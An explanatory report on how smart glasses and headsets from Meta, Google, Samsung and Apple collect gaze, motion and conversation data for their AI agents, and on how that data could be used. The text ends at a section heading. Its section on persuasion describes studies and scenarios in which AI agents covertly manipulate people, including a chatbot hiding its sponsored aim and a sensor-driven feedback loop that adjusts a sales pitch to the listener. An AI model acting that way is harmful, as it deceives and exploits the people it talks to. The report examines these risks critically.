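A headset's camera shows what is in front of the wearer, and gaze shows which part of it has their attention. *In the Eye of MLLM* (Peng, Hua and colleagues, 2025) tested whether gaze helps language models that accept images to understand what someone is doing and why. It used 1,757 multiple-choice questions about 913 first-person video clips, more than half of them filmed in kitchens. One question asks what the wearer looked at right after first reading a recipe, and the correct answer is a bottle of sesame oil.

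The researchers gave the models the gaze data in three forms: coordinates in the text, a red circle on each frame, and a heat map of where the person had been looking. Without gaze, OpenAI's GPT-4o mini answered 57.0% of the questions correctly, and its best result with gaze was 58.8%. A larger model, Qwen2.5-VL-72B, improved from 60.5% to 66.3%. People scored 83.8%, and guessing would give 20%.

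The test favours gaze because a model from the same Qwen2.5-VL family used the gaze data to write the questions, and many of them ask directly where the person was looking. The questions about reasons are closer to what a profiler might want. Adding gaze data raised Qwen's score on these from 79.3% with video alone to 84.3%. The reasons were mostly innocent, such as shuffling cards to make a game fair, so the result is weak evidence of whether gaze reveals private motives.

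Both models are old by the standards of late 2026. Newer ones may make better use of gaze, or they may interpret the video well enough to need gaze less. The test also measures only what gaze adds to video, and nobody seems to have repeated it with a conversation in which the wearer reveals something about themselves.

### The scores side by side

The table lists the best score for each source and each combination, even where those scores came from different types of model. The second-to-last column shows the gain, which is the combined score minus the better single-source score. Gains are comparable only between rows that use the same measure.

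| Prediction and measure | Words, voice or video alone | Eyes, face or body alone | Both | Gain | Sample |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Memory problems, from describing a picture (AUC), Barral and colleagues | 0.73 | 0.77 | 0.80 | +0.03 | 141 people |
| Memory problems, from describing a picture (AUC), Jang and colleagues | 0.78 | 0.73 | 0.80 | +0.02 | 162 people, 126 with eye data |
| Memory problems, from reading aloud (AUC), Jang and colleagues | 0.79 | 0.73 | 0.82 | +0.03 | 162 people, 126 with eye data |
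| Mild impairment, from reading aloud (AUC), Fraser and colleagues | 0.64 | 0.73 | 0.72, with answers to questions | −0.01 | 55 people |
| Alzheimer's disease (accuracy), Moro‐Velazquez and colleagues | 75.3–77.4% | 75.3–77.4% | 77.9%, with handwriting | at least +0.5 points | 24 people |
| Arousal, 2017 (agreement), O'Dwyer and colleagues | 0.339 | 0.154 | 0.351 | +0.012 | 150 recordings |
| Valence, 2017 (agreement), O'Dwyer and colleagues | 0.230 | 0.212 | 0.275 | +0.045 | 150 recordings |
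| Arousal, 2019 (agreement), O'Dwyer and colleagues | 0.675 | 0.326 | 0.737 | +0.062 | 23 people, 8 of them in this test |
| Valence, 2019 (agreement), O'Dwyer and colleagues | 0.103 | 0.080 | 0.059 | −0.044 | 23 people, 8 of them in this test |
| Depression in adolescents (AUC), Wu and colleagues | not used | 0.921 | not tested | unknown | 115 people |
| Depression level, words and face (accuracy), Cenacchi and colleagues | 86.2% | 41.3% | 85.7% | −0.5 points | 405 records |
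| Depression, words with voice and brain signals (F1), Nurfidausi and colleagues | 0.863 | 0.446 | 0.864 | +0.001 | 38 people |
| Intentions, GPT-4o mini (accuracy), Peng and colleagues | 57.0% | not tested | 58.8% | +1.8 points | 1,757 questions |
| Intentions, Qwen2.5-VL-72B (accuracy), Peng and colleagues | 60.5% | not tested | 66.3% | +5.8 points | 1,757 questions |

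## Which companies hold both kinds of data today?

Among the makers of headsets and smart glasses, Meta comes closest to holding both kinds of data. It keeps what wearers say to its AI agent, and it can also receive images, movement data and, from one older headset, gaze data. Google keeps conversations too, but it promises to keep less of what its new glasses' cameras capture. Apple designed its headset so that gaze data never reaches the company. A company with both kinds of data could easily run the experiment that nobody has published, but nobody has shown that any of these three matches wearers' conversations with their gaze or movement to profile them.

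Most of the evidence comes from the companies' own policies, which set out only what the companies may do. Journalists, workers and plaintiffs have supplied some evidence of what companies actually do, almost all of it about Meta's glasses.

### What Meta keeps from its glasses

Until April 2025, wearers of Ray-Ban Meta glasses could stop Meta from storing recordings of their voices. MacRumors (2025) reported that Meta then emailed customers that it had removed the option. In the same email, Meta announced that its agent, Meta AI, would be able to use the camera unless the wearer turned off the "Hey Meta" wake phrase.

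Under its *AI Glasses Voice Privacy Notice* (2025), Meta stores the audio and a transcript by default for up to one year, and uses them to improve its products and train its speech technology. Trained reviewers hear some of the recordings with the pitch changed to disguise the speaker, which doesn't hide a name or diagnosis that someone says aloud. If the glasses wake by mistake, Meta stores that recording too, and deletes it within 90 days of detecting the mistake. Recordings include background sound, so the wearer's remark about blood pressure and the voice of the child in the background could stay on Meta's servers for a year unless the wearer finds the recording in the app and deletes it.

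Engadget's *Are Ray-Ban Meta glasses a privacy risk?* reports that Meta does not let most users opt out entirely of having their recordings and transcripts stored. In India, however, users can choose a setting that makes Meta delete them as soon as it has processed them.

Wearers of Meta's AI glasses can download their voice activity logs. The download can include the glasses' serial number along with transcripts and audio, according to Meta's *Manage your voice activity log for AI glasses*. If Meta files other data from the glasses under the same number, it could link that data to the conversations without having to guess from timestamps which records match.

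The other data the glasses send is harder to identify. In an August 2025 disclosure, Meta (2025) states that the glasses continuously generate data about their performance, use and surroundings, and can store it on the glasses, the phone and Meta's servers. Meta decides case by case how long to keep it. The disclosure lists file formats, such as audio files and decimal numbers, but not the sensors that produce the data, so a reader can't tell whether it includes a log of head movements.

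A Meta spokesperson said in 2025 that photos and videos taken with its smart glasses stay on the wearer's phone, and that Meta does not use them for training unless the wearer shares them with Meta AI, a cloud service or another company's product (PetaPixel, *Meta Updates Smart Glasses Policy to Expand AI Data Collection*, 2025). Asking Meta AI about something in view, such as a tin of soup, counts as sharing because Meta AI needs the image to answer.

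Meta handles muscle signals more cautiously. Its wristband interprets them on the device and sends the glasses a command, such as "play music". But according to Meta's *Wrist Input Privacy Notice* (2026), if a wearer reports a fault, Meta receives the raw signals from that support session, links them to the wearer's account, and keeps them until the wearer deletes them or closes the account.

### The footage that contractors saw

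Early in 2026, two Swedish newspapers reported that contractors had reviewed recordings from Meta's glasses showing people undressing, having sex and watching pornography. Inshorts' *What does Meta's privacy policy say* summarizes the investigation and quotes Meta's policy, which warns that review of conversations with its AI may be "automated or manual". eWeek's *Meta AI Glasses Footage Reviewed by Humans, Including Intimate Moments* reports that workers also described footage of people using the toilet and recordings from glasses left running in a private room.

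According to eWeek, Meta's contract reviewers read transcripts to check whether the agent had correctly answered questions about what was in the camera's view. They could hardly judge that without seeing the image, so they apparently had a simple combined record of the wearer's words and what the camera captured at that moment. The reporting does not mention gaze or motion data.

Meta told the BBC that, to improve the product, contractors may review what people share with Meta AI, and that it first filters the data to protect privacy, for example by blurring. The workers' accounts suggest that the filter often failed or did not cover everything. Komando (2026), in *Smart glasses may be feeding your face to AI*, says that workers in Kenya reportedly saw unredacted footage and that Meta has since dropped the contract for that work. Meta's notices still allow human review.

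More than 70 people have sued, alleging that workers who labelled data for AI saw their private photos and videos. One US complaint alleges that Meta did not clearly disclose human review and advertised more privacy than its terms provide, according to ChatAI's *Meta Faces U.S. Lawsuit Over Privacy Practices in AI Smart Glasses*. Meta responds that its privacy policies and terms of service describe the practice. In September 2026, courts were still considering privacy lawsuits over the glasses, and several British venues, including the pub chain Wetherspoon, had restricted them, according to the Reuters story *From smart glasses to AI pins* (BNN Bloomberg, 2026).

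US senators Ron Wyden and Ed Markey say Meta may be training its AI on pictures of people who did not know its glasses were filming them. They have asked Meta whether those people can ever get the data deleted, Komando reported on 6 November 2026. Komando reports no reply from Meta. The spokesperson's 2025 statement only partly covers the question, because it says training depends on what the wearer shares, which a stranger in the picture cannot control. The glasses' owner can turn off the "Store visual data from AI experiences" setting, but this does not affect voice recordings.

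The contractor reports show that people looked at intimate footage, but not how often this happened with the 7 million pairs sold in 2025, or whether anyone at Meta used the footage to learn about particular wearers.

### Conversations that personalise advertising

In October 2025, Meta (2025) announced that it would use people's spoken or written conversations with its AI features to choose the posts and advertisements they see. The change took effect on 16 December. In Meta's example, someone who chats with the agent about hiking might see hiking groups, friends' posts about trails and advertisements for boots.

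The announcement does not mention glasses, but Meta's term "AI at Meta" includes the AI features on Ray-Ban glasses, according to Briefly's *Meta's New Privacy Policy Opens Up AI Chats for Targeted Ads*. The policy covers prompts, responses, requested actions and feedback, as well as what other people tell the AI about a user, according to Open Terms Archive's *Facebook now uses AI interactions to personalise experiences and ads*. The change tracker ConductAtlas reports that Meta updated the policy again on 23 July 2026 with details about AI agents and how it personalises AI.

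Meta makes three exceptions. It introduced the change in "most regions", but initially left out the European Union, the United Kingdom and South Korea. It uses conversations across its services only for accounts that the user has linked in its Accounts Center, so a WhatsApp account outside the Center does not affect adverts on Instagram. It also does not show people adverts based on conversations about health, religion, sexual orientation, politics, ethnic origin, philosophical beliefs or trade union membership.

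The health exception should cover the wearer's remark about blood pressure, but may not cover "Find me a low-salt soup", which Meta's software could classify as health or cooking. If the software classified it as cooking, an advertiser could reach people with high blood pressure without Meta using a topic it counts as health. Meta does not explain in the announcement how it would classify such a request. The exception applies only to adverts, not to recommended posts.

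### Meta's headsets

Meta AI follows different rules on Quest headsets, where Meta stores transcripts by default but keeps voice recordings only if the wearer allows it (Meta, 2025). Again, Meta may store this data for up to one year, and trained reviewers may see it. For dictation on the same headsets, Meta deletes both the recording and the transcript once the text is ready, under its *Voice Dictation Privacy Notice* (2026). Meta therefore keeps a transcript if the wearer asks the agent to send a message rather than dictating it.

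The Quest Pro is the only Quest with eye tracking. Meta no longer sells it, but its privacy rules matter because people still use it and the VR Glasses planned for 2027 will also track the eyes. Under Meta's *Eye Tracking Privacy Notice* (2025), the headset deletes its images of the eyes after computing where the wearer is looking. The gaze data may go to Meta's servers, for instance to animate an avatar's eyes in a multiplayer app. If wearers agree to share additional data, Meta may also collect information about how they use the headset, including eye tracking, to personalise their experience.

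Meta's supplemental privacy policy has the fullest list of what the company may collect. The Canadian version, which took effect on 29 June 2026, covers the position of the headset and controllers, hand and body movement, gaze, facial expression, the size of the room and the distances between objects in it, and conversations with Meta AI (Meta, 2026). These include conversations with game characters that run on generative AI, the kind of character that Bozkir and colleagues had in mind.

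The policy is ambiguous about whether Meta may use all this data for advertising. One sentence allows Meta to use the information it collects through its VR products for purposes that include ads. Read literally, that covers gaze and room size. A more specific passage on personalised advertising lists only the wearer's profile name, picture and activity, such as the apps they use. The narrower reading seems more natural, and there is no evidence that Meta targets ads by gaze, but the policy does not rule out doing so.

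### Google's promises of 12 November 2026

The Samsung glasses that go on sale on 10 December 2026 are Google's first with Gemini. Samsung supplies the computing hardware, and the eyewear brands Warby Parker and Gentle Monster designed the frames. Shahram Izadi heads Google's work on extended reality. On 12 November, he described in *Designing for privacy on intelligent eyewear* (Izadi, 2026) how Google intends to protect wearers and the people around them.

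Pogorelec (2026), in *Google smart glasses privacy features cover wearers and the people around them*, lists the main promises:

- When the wearer asks Gemini about something in view, the glasses redact bystanders' faces before Gemini processes the image.
- Google does not keep these images in the wearer's Gemini history or use them to train AI or target adverts.
- The glasses encrypt their data, which stays encrypted on its way to the phone or the cloud.
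- Directional microphones focus on the wearer's voice by default.
- A light shows when the wearer is taking a photo or video, and the camera stops if someone covers the light.
- Google Play bans apps that use the camera to identify faces in real time or to live-stream on social media.

Pogorelec notes that the redaction, voice focus and tamper detection are design intentions, and advises organisations to test them before allowing the glasses near sensitive material. Private AI Compute, Google's protected cloud environment for processing personal data, is not yet available on the glasses. As of July 2026, Google had not documented which tasks would run on the glasses, the phone or the cloud, according to eWeek's *Google's Android XR Glasses Add Tamper Detection, but Key Privacy Questions Remain*.

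The redaction protects bystanders more than wearers. In the kitchen, it would remove a visitor's face but leave the box of blood pressure tablets on the counter. According to KSL's *Google knows smart glasses have a privacy problem*, it also applies only to questions for Gemini, not to photos the wearer saves. If the wearer later shares one of those photos with Gemini from the phone, a different rule applies. Under Google's *Gemini Apps Privacy Notice* (2026), Google may then use the photo to improve its services, with the help of human reviewers, unless the wearer has turned off the Keep Activity setting. Whether an image of the kitchen enters training can therefore depend on how the wearer asks about it.

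### What Gemini keeps of the conversation

Google's promises about images do not cover conversations with Gemini. Under the Gemini notice, which applies on Android XR, Google keeps chats for 18 months by default and uses them to train its models. People review some of these chats. Reviewers at outside companies receive them without the account attached, and Google keeps these copies for up to three years, even if the wearer deletes the original. If the wearer turns off Keep Activity, Google keeps new chats for 72 hours and does not train on them, unless the wearer sends feedback.

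Saved chats include Gemini's answers as well as the wearer's questions. If the wearer asks whether a soup is suitable and Gemini replies that this brand has too much salt for someone with high blood pressure, Google can discard the image and still have a written record of what it showed. This is an inference from Google's eyewear promises and the Gemini notice. Google has not said that it removes such descriptions.

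Google treats audio more cautiously than text. It does not use audio recordings, or video from live conversations with Gemini, to improve its services unless the user allows it. Samsung executive James Choi made a similar promise in July 2026, saying the company's glasses would not use audio, video or screen-sharing data to train AI, according to Android Authority's *Here's how Samsung's smart glasses will keep perverts away (hopefully)* (2026). The promise covers almost the same data as Google's default, and neither includes transcripts. Android Authority asked whether Samsung's promise included still images.

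Google states that it does not use Gemini chats to show adverts and that it will tell users clearly if this changes. However, if the wearer asks Gemini to add low-salt soup to their Google shopping cart, Google saves the purchase data in Google Wallet and may use it for adverts, depending on the wearer's settings.

Google also replaces the location stored with a chat with an area larger than three square kilometres that has at least 1,000 users. Knowing both the home and work areas still narrows down who the wearer could be. If the home area has 1,000 users and one in 100 of them works in the wearer's work area, only about ten people fit both. Other Google services may keep a more precise location under their own settings.

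Google's glasses may need a lot of this information to be useful. In *Inside Google's plan to win over your face with AI glasses*, Google product manager Juston Payne told Tom's Guide that the glasses use the camera to work out where the wearer is and which way they are facing, so that Gemini can give directions. Gemini can also use information it already has about the user, which may include sensitive details from earlier chats if the user has turned on its Memory feature.

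### Who learns where the wearer looks

Neither Google's new glasses nor Meta's show the agent exactly where the wearer is looking. Most devices on sale today that combine eye tracking with an agent are headsets, chiefly Samsung's Galaxy XR and Apple's Vision Pro. Samsung and Apple have taken opposite approaches to letting apps use gaze.

On the Galaxy XR, an app with the wearer's permission receives a continuous stream of gaze data. Android Developers lists no permission for head movement data. SamMobile (2025) reported that when an app asks for the front camera, Android XR sends it a video of the wearer's avatar, animated from head, hand, eye and face tracking. A video-call app with only camera permission could presumably learn from the avatar when the wearer smiles or looks away, though less precisely than from the tracking data.

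Apple doesn't give Vision Pro apps information about where the wearer is looking until the wearer selects something. The system highlights a button when the wearer looks at it, but the app receives the selection only when the wearer taps their fingers together. If someone using a shopping app looks at the beer for three seconds and then chooses the soup, the app receives only the choice of soup. On a Galaxy XR, an app with gaze permission could also detect that they looked at the beer.

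Apple also says that gaze data does not go to Apple or to websites. But an app that fills the wearer's view can track the position of the head and, with permission, receive hand movements and a map of the surroundings. Head direction is a rough substitute for gaze, so an app could still detect which end of a virtual shelf interested the wearer.

Apple's 2025 rules allow it to keep transcripts from its agent, Siri, for up to two years, the first six months under a random identifier instead of the user's account. It keeps audio only from people who opt in. In January 2025, Apple stated that it had never used Siri data to build marketing profiles or made it available for advertising. Under its policies, Apple therefore holds some of what wearers tell Siri but no data about where they look.

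### The products side by side

The table shows what the policies and developer documents allow. "By choice" means the wearer has to turn the option on. The entries for Apple are based on the rules it published in 2024 and 2025.

| | Meta's AI glasses | Meta Quest headsets | Google and Samsung glasses | Samsung Galaxy XR | Apple Vision Pro |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Sensor data that can leave the device | Images for Meta AI; other data, sensors not named | Movement and room size; gaze from the Quest Pro | Images for Gemini, with faces redacted; location | Video shared with Gemini; location; the Gemini notice does not list gaze | Not gaze |
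| What apps can receive | Camera and microphone data, with permission | Head and controller movement; gaze on the Quest Pro, with permission | Camera images, with permission | Gaze, face, hands and room, each with permission | Selections; hands and surroundings, with permission; not gaze |
| Where speech to the agent goes | Meta | Meta | Google | Google | Apple, unless the headset can handle it |
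| How long the company keeps it | Up to 1 year | Transcripts up to 1 year; audio by choice | 18 months by default; up to 3 years if reviewed | 18 months by default; up to 3 years if reviewed | Transcripts up to 2 years; audio by choice |
| Do people review it? | Yes, some | Yes, some; audio by choice | Yes, some | Yes, some | Audio by choice |
| Does it feed advertising? | Yes, in most regions, except sensitive topics | Yes, in most regions, except sensitive topics | No | No | No |
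| Does it train AI? | Yes | Transcripts yes; audio by choice | Chats by default; not images from questions | Chats by default; audio and live video by choice | Audio by choice |

### Does any policy address joining the two?

None of these policies expressly allows or forbids a company to join conversations with gaze or motion data. Apple comes closest to preventing it, because it never receives the gaze data. Google's notice gives a detailed list of the information Gemini collects, including the names of smart home devices and playlists. The list does not mention gaze, hand movement or head movement, but it includes "context info from devices", which is broad enough to cover them.

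Meta's documents connect the two kinds of data most closely. Its disclosure for the Meta AI app gives a single list of purposes for data from the glasses and the app, including providing and improving Meta's products. This lets Meta use both kinds of data for the same purposes, but it doesn't necessarily permit Meta to match them person by person, and whether the law would allow that is a separate question.

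Meta's headsets can combine both kinds of data by accident when they crash. Under the supplemental policy, a headset that crashes sends Meta a log with the user's ID, the time and small fragments from any camera and microphone in use. The log may also contain recent gaze data, according to the eye-tracking notice. If a Quest Pro crashed while its wearer was talking to the agent, it could therefore send fragments of their speech and gaze data in the same file. Meta states that it uses these logs only to diagnose and fix problems, and the fragments are probably too short to reveal much. Meta also records the last few minutes of audio, video and other interactions in Worlds, its social virtual reality service, so that users can report abuse. It deletes the recordings on a rolling basis unless someone files a report.

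The first company to deliberately combine conversation and gaze data may be an app developer rather than Meta or Google, since an app with its own AI agent can receive both if the wearer allows it. Meta's rules limit what developers may do with gaze data, but Meta also warns wearers that it does not control how other companies' apps use, store or share that data.

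## What could someone do with the combined record?

A company that holds both a wearer's conversations and their sensor data could most easily use them to sell things. If the wearer in the kitchen asks for low-salt soup, a shop could offer them some. If a gaze log shows that they also looked at the beer for three seconds, the shop could offer them beer too, even though they never mentioned it.

No published trial appears to have measured how much more a shop would sell this way. But *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations* (Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro, 2026) found that an agent can steer shoppers through conversation alone. The researchers asked 2,012 regular e-book readers to choose a book from a catalogue. They had secretly marked a random fifth of the books as sponsored, so someone choosing blindly would take a sponsored book 20% of the time.

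| How the shop promoted sponsored books | Chose a sponsored book | Accuracy in naming promoted books |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Search engine, sponsored books near the top | 22.4% | 2.9% |
| Chatbot, sponsored books first, neutral descriptions | 26.8% | 3.6% |
| Chatbot with instructions to persuade | 61.2% | 17.9% |
| The same, with a warning and "Sponsored" labels | 55.5% | 35.1% |
| The same, with instructions to hide its aim | 40.7% | 9.5% |

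The last column counts anyone who noticed no promotion as zero. Labels lowered the share who chose a sponsored book by only 5.7 percentage points, which could be due to chance. However, people had little at stake. When the researchers offered a dollar in place of the chosen book, between 61% and 70% of each group took the dollar. A chatbot might have less influence on someone choosing a car.

Abdrabou and colleagues rate advertising based on gaze as a low risk and behavioural tracking that lets an AI system adapt in real time as a high one. These ratings are judgements, not measurements, but the distinction is useful because a shop with last week's gaze data can guess better what to offer, while an agent that receives gaze data during a conversation can also change its argument before the conversation ends.

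### The feedback-loop argument

Louis Rosenberg, who worked on an early augmented reality system at a US Air Force laboratory in the 1990s, considers this second ability the main danger. In *AI-powered Augmented Reality as a Threat Vector for Human Manipulation* (2026), he compares it to a thermostat, which measures a room's temperature, turns the heater on or off to bring the room closer to a target, and measures again. The wearer is the room, a sponsor's aim is the target, the headset's sensors are the thermometer, and an AI agent is the thermostat. The agent tries to influence the wearer, detects the reaction, adjusts its tactics and repeats.

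Rosenberg imagines a man in a coffeehouse who is looking for a new car. While he glances away, his augmented reality glasses add a lifelike couple to the next table. The couple chat about nothing in particular until his gaze or a slight smile shows that he is listening, and then they mention how happy they are with their new car. They talk more about performance if he pays more attention when they discuss the engine, and drop the sound system if he loses interest in it. His reactions influence the whole conversation, although he never speaks and doesn't know that it is an advert.

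*DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster* (2026) distinguishes persuasion, which can rely on reasons a person consciously weighs, from manipulation, which often hides the influencer's intentions or exploits weaknesses in people's judgment. By that standard, the couple would be manipulating the man even if everything they said about the car were true.

Steering a person is harder than the thermostat comparison suggests. A thermometer measures the temperature the householder wants to control, but no sensor measures willingness to buy a car. Pupils can widen with either interest or annoyance. In Rosenberg's example they contract at a provocative remark, although arousal usually widens them. Turning on the heater also reliably warms the room, whereas the agent has to work out which change of argument would sway a particular person. If the same argument works best on nearly everyone, the agent gains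 little by adjusting it.

Rosenberg answers some of this by arguing that the agent can learn over time. A platform could record which tactics worked on someone across hundreds of conversations, while that person believed they were talking to a different character each time. The platform would also have a record of what the person eventually bought, which is a much better measure of success than pupil measurements.

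### Does knowing the listener help?

Trials of personalised persuasion are a partial test, because they measure how much more persuasive a model becomes when it tailors its arguments. *On the conversational persuasiveness of GPT-4* (Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues, 2025) reports an experiment in which 900 people held ten-minute written debates on questions such as whether students should wear uniforms. Each participant debated either another person or OpenAI's GPT-4. Half of the opponents of each kind received the participant's gender, age, ethnicity, education, employment status and political affiliation.

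GPT-4 with these facts was clearly more persuasive than a human opponent without them. The odds that a participant would agree more with their opponent's side afterwards were 81% higher with GPT-4. The researchers also reported that GPT-4 did significantly better with the facts than without them, which became the best-known evidence that personal information makes a model more persuasive. But they had made a calculation error, which *Author Correction* (Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues, September 2026) corrected. The facts raised the odds by an estimated 49%, with a margin of error from a 3% reduction to a 128% increase, so the trial doesn't establish that personal information helped GPT-4, though it may well have.

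*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025), a study with about 85 times as many people, found a small but real gain from personalisation. In it, 76,977 British adults discussed political issues with one of 19 AI models and rated their agreement with a statement from 0 to 100 before and after the conversation. Personalisation, which included telling the model what the person thought and why, moved opinions by an extra 0.43 points on average and never by more than 1. Telling the model to concentrate on facts and evidence had a much larger effect, raising the total shift from 8.3 points with a basic instruction to 10.6.

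Both studies used personal information collected before the conversation, whereas Rosenberg's argument is about reactions during it. Hackenburg and colleagues also found that a conversation was 41% to 52% more persuasive than a 200-word message by the same model, perhaps partly because the model could answer each person's objections. If so, a model can already adapt to people's reactions in ordinary conversation, and sensors would add only the reactions that people keep to themselves.

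The researchers also built something close to Rosenberg's thermostat, using written replies instead of sensor readings. At each turn, a second model predicted which of at least 12 possible responses would change the person's mind most, and sent that one. This made the models modestly more persuasive, adding 2.3 points for open models and about 0.6 for commercial ones.

Tailoring can also backfire. In *Prosocial Persuasion at Scale* (2026), personalised appeals for donations raised more money than generic ones in one of two studies, but appeals personalised for the wrong sort of person consistently did worse than generic ones. An agent that mistakes a heart rate raised by climbing stairs for a sign of anger might therefore persuade better without the heart data.

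### A trial with headset sensors

The 2026 experiment by Wei and colleagues, in which 24 people argued with a chatbot in virtual reality, is the closest test of the loop with bodily signals. When the chatbot received their heart rate and pupil size, participants rated it as more persuasive, and their opinions moved towards its side in 25 of 47 conversations, compared with 12 of 46 without the signals. The signals were associated with an extra shift of 0.57 points on the seven-point scale.

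That effect looks much larger than the effect of personalisation in the big political study, but the instructions that came with the signals may explain it, as they may explain the ratings. Hackenburg and colleagues found that changing the instructions alone could make a model 27% more persuasive. In the headset trial, the chatbot also argued differently when it had the signals and the instructions. On average, 68% of its replies contained a question mark, compared with 92% otherwise. A developer could probably get a chatbot to ask fewer questions without using the signals.

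A better comparison would give the chatbot the same instructions but somebody else's heart rate and pupil data. If it persuaded people just as well, the sensors would add nothing. Until someone runs that test, the evidence supports the claim that adaptive agents can be persuasive, but not that using the listener's sensor data makes them much more persuasive.

Halfway through, the researchers told participants that the chatbot could receive their bodily signals. The advantage in rated persuasiveness then fell from 1.42 points to 0.33, which could be chance. But there was no clear sign that the signals had less effect on opinions. Since everyone learned about the sensors at the same point, fatigue or practice may explain part of the change. One participant knew that the chatbot was using the signals but "couldn't really tell what it was doing" with them.

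### Screening applicants and customers

An employer that trains staff in virtual reality with an AI tutor could collect both the headset's sensor data and what staff tell the tutor. Staff can avoid mentioning an illness, but they can't easily disguise how they reach for things or where they look. Vivek Nair, who led the Beat Saber research, said in *A.I. can use VR headset data to predict users' personal data* (Counts, 2023) that such data could support guesses about income, disability, health and even political preference. Any of these could interest an employer or insurer. What someone tells the tutor might also explain a pattern in the sensor data, such as one arm being slow because of an old tennis injury.

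Neither Counts nor Abdrabou and colleagues report a case of an employer or insurer screening people this way. An employer or insurer that did would probably turn away many people by mistake. Suppose 40 of 1,000 applicants have a condition, and a program using sensor data is right about 80% of those who have it and 80% of those who don't. It flags 32 people correctly and 192 wrongly. If adding the conversation raises both figures to 85%, the program flags 34 correctly and 144 wrongly. That is more accurate, but about four in five of the people it flags don't have the condition.

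The mistakes may also affect some people more than others. Abdrabou and colleagues point out that eye tracking is less accurate for people with some disabilities, so a program could wrongly classify a poor recording as a sign of poor health or inattention.

### Impersonation and deception

A criminal who stole a wearer's conversations could use facts from them, such as the name of the wearer's doctor, to make a false message believable. Sensor data could help the criminal imitate the wearer. Abdrabou and colleagues suggest that AI could imitate a person's eye movements closely enough to pass a gaze-based security check or make a fake of that person more convincing, but they did not test these scenarios. If such an attack became practical, it would be hard to recover from, because people can't change the way their eyes move as they would a stolen password.

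Researchers have tested how a wearer might deceive the person opposite. In *On the Feasibility of Using MultiModal LLMs to Execute AR Social Engineering*, Bi, Ye and colleagues (2025) studied 60 people in simulated social situations, where some participants used augmented reality glasses and a language model to win another person's trust. Afterwards, 93.3% said they would probably or definitely open a photo link from the wearer, and 85% said they would take a phone call.

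These figures overstate what the experiment shows. They record what people said they would do after a friendly conversation in a study they had agreed to join, and nobody sent them a malicious link. The paper also gives no figures for conversations without the glasses, so many participants might have answered the same way after an ordinary chat. *PhySE* (2026), a paper on a later system, describes the earlier systems as not strong enough for practical settings.

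### Courts and police

A court or police force could demand whatever records a company has kept, and the combined record could support either an accusation or an alibi. For example, a transcript might show that someone using the wearer's account asked for a recipe at eight in the evening. Location data could show where the device was, and movement data could help determine whether the wearer or someone else in the household was using it.

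These uses are inferences from what devices record. Identifying a wearer from the record might not be reliable enough for a trial. When Miller and colleagues studied virtual reality classes, they identified only about half of the students by comparing five minutes of movement with recordings from earlier weeks. Bodily reactions would be even weaker evidence, because a wearer's pulse could rise when the agent mentioned a burglary whether they had committed it or been its victim.

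How much authorities can obtain depends on what the company stores. Apple has no gaze data from the Vision Pro to hand over, while Meta may have a year of voice recordings from a pair of glasses.

### People who never chose the device

Suppose a friend comes to dinner and the wearer asks the agent, "What can I cook for Daniel? He's just had his gallbladder out." The chat now contains Daniel's name and the fact that he had the operation, while the glasses may have captured his face, his voice and the time of his visit. Daniel has no account where he can find or delete any of this. Google's redaction of faces would not remove his name or the mention of his operation from the chat.

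Wearers are less willing to protect bystanders than bystanders would like. *Mind the Gap* (Wang, Peng and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 232 current or potential wearers of camera glasses and 293 potential bystanders in China. The bystanders wanted more control over how recordings were shared than the wearers were prepared to give, and they placed more importance on bystanders being asked first than the wearers did. Between 65% and 90% of bystanders said they would act to protect themselves in sensitive settings.

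People can only object to a recording they notice, and the small indicator light on some glasses is hard to see in bright surroundings. It is unclear how many people miss it. *Smart Glasses for Ubiquitous Computing* (2026) notes that one study of everyday use relied on wearers' accounts of bystanders and did not directly measure how many bystanders noticed the camera.

On 31 August 2026, plaintiffs expanded a US class action over Meta's glasses to include bystanders who had never worn them, according to The News International's *Meta glasses lawsuit now covers people who never wore them* (2026). They allege that video from the glasses went to Sama, a Nairobi contractor. In a separate case, a user alleges that his glasses recorded several conversations even though he hadn't said the trigger words, according to Law360's *Meta Glasses Record Convos Without Being Asked, Suit Says*. If that is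 true, the people he was talking to had even less reason to expect a recording.

Two parents and their children have also sued Meta over unreleased facial recognition software connected to its glasses, according to AV Club's *More parents sue Meta over how it treats their children*. Courts have not yet decided whether these allegations are true. Such software could identify Daniel from his face even if the wearer never mentioned him.

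### When the wearer benefits

An inference that would keep someone from getting a job could also get them to a doctor earlier. Suppose the program that flagged 34 ill applicants and 144 healthy ones had instead screened 1,000 wearers and advised those it flagged to see a doctor. The 34 ill people would have had a chance of earlier treatment, while the 144 healthy ones would have had some worry and an unnecessary appointment. Many people might accept that trade if they could choose it. A headset could also compare a wearer's speech and eye movements with their own from a year before, whereas the dementia experiments had to compare patients with other people. Nobody has yet shown that comparing wearers with their own past records would detect illness earlier.

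The benefits for accessibility are easier to see. Abdrabou and colleagues cite reviews of eye tracking as an aid for people with amyotrophic lateral sclerosis, which gradually takes away movement and often speech, and as a way to control robotic arms. If an agent could also use gaze data, someone who tires quickly when speaking could look at a cup and say "that one" instead of describing it.

Language models can also use bodily signals to support people. Wei and colleagues cite systems that use wearable data to help people manage stress or sleep better, and another that helps them cut down on problematic smartphone use. People using these systems have chosen or accepted the help, unlike participants in the first half of the persuasion experiment.

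Some people may welcome even a persuasive feedback loop. Someone giving up smoking might want an agent to detect their stress and talk them out of buying cigarettes. Rosenberg proposes banning real-time loops in which AI agents optimise their persuasive impact. Read literally, that ban would rule out this agent as well as the couple in the coffeehouse. A narrower ban could cover only loops that serve a sponsor, but it would be harder to enforce against a company that sells both nicotine patches and advice on quitting.

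Rosenberg also wants to stop platforms from keeping data about wearers' behaviour. This rule would prevent a company from learning over several years which tactics work on someone, but it would also prevent the year-on-year comparison that might reveal an illness. It would not stop the couple in the coffeehouse, who need only the man's reactions from the last few seconds.

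## Do wearers understand the combination, and do notices and permissions help?

Rosenberg's proposed bans would protect wearers whether or not they understood what an agent can do with their sensor data. Notices and permissions leave the decision to wearers, so they work only if wearers know what they are agreeing to. Most people know that a headset records them, but few seem to notice how much it records in the background. Researchers have mostly asked about one kind of data at a time, and nobody appears to have tested whether wearers understand what their conversations and sensor data reveal together.

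### A survey about agents in headsets

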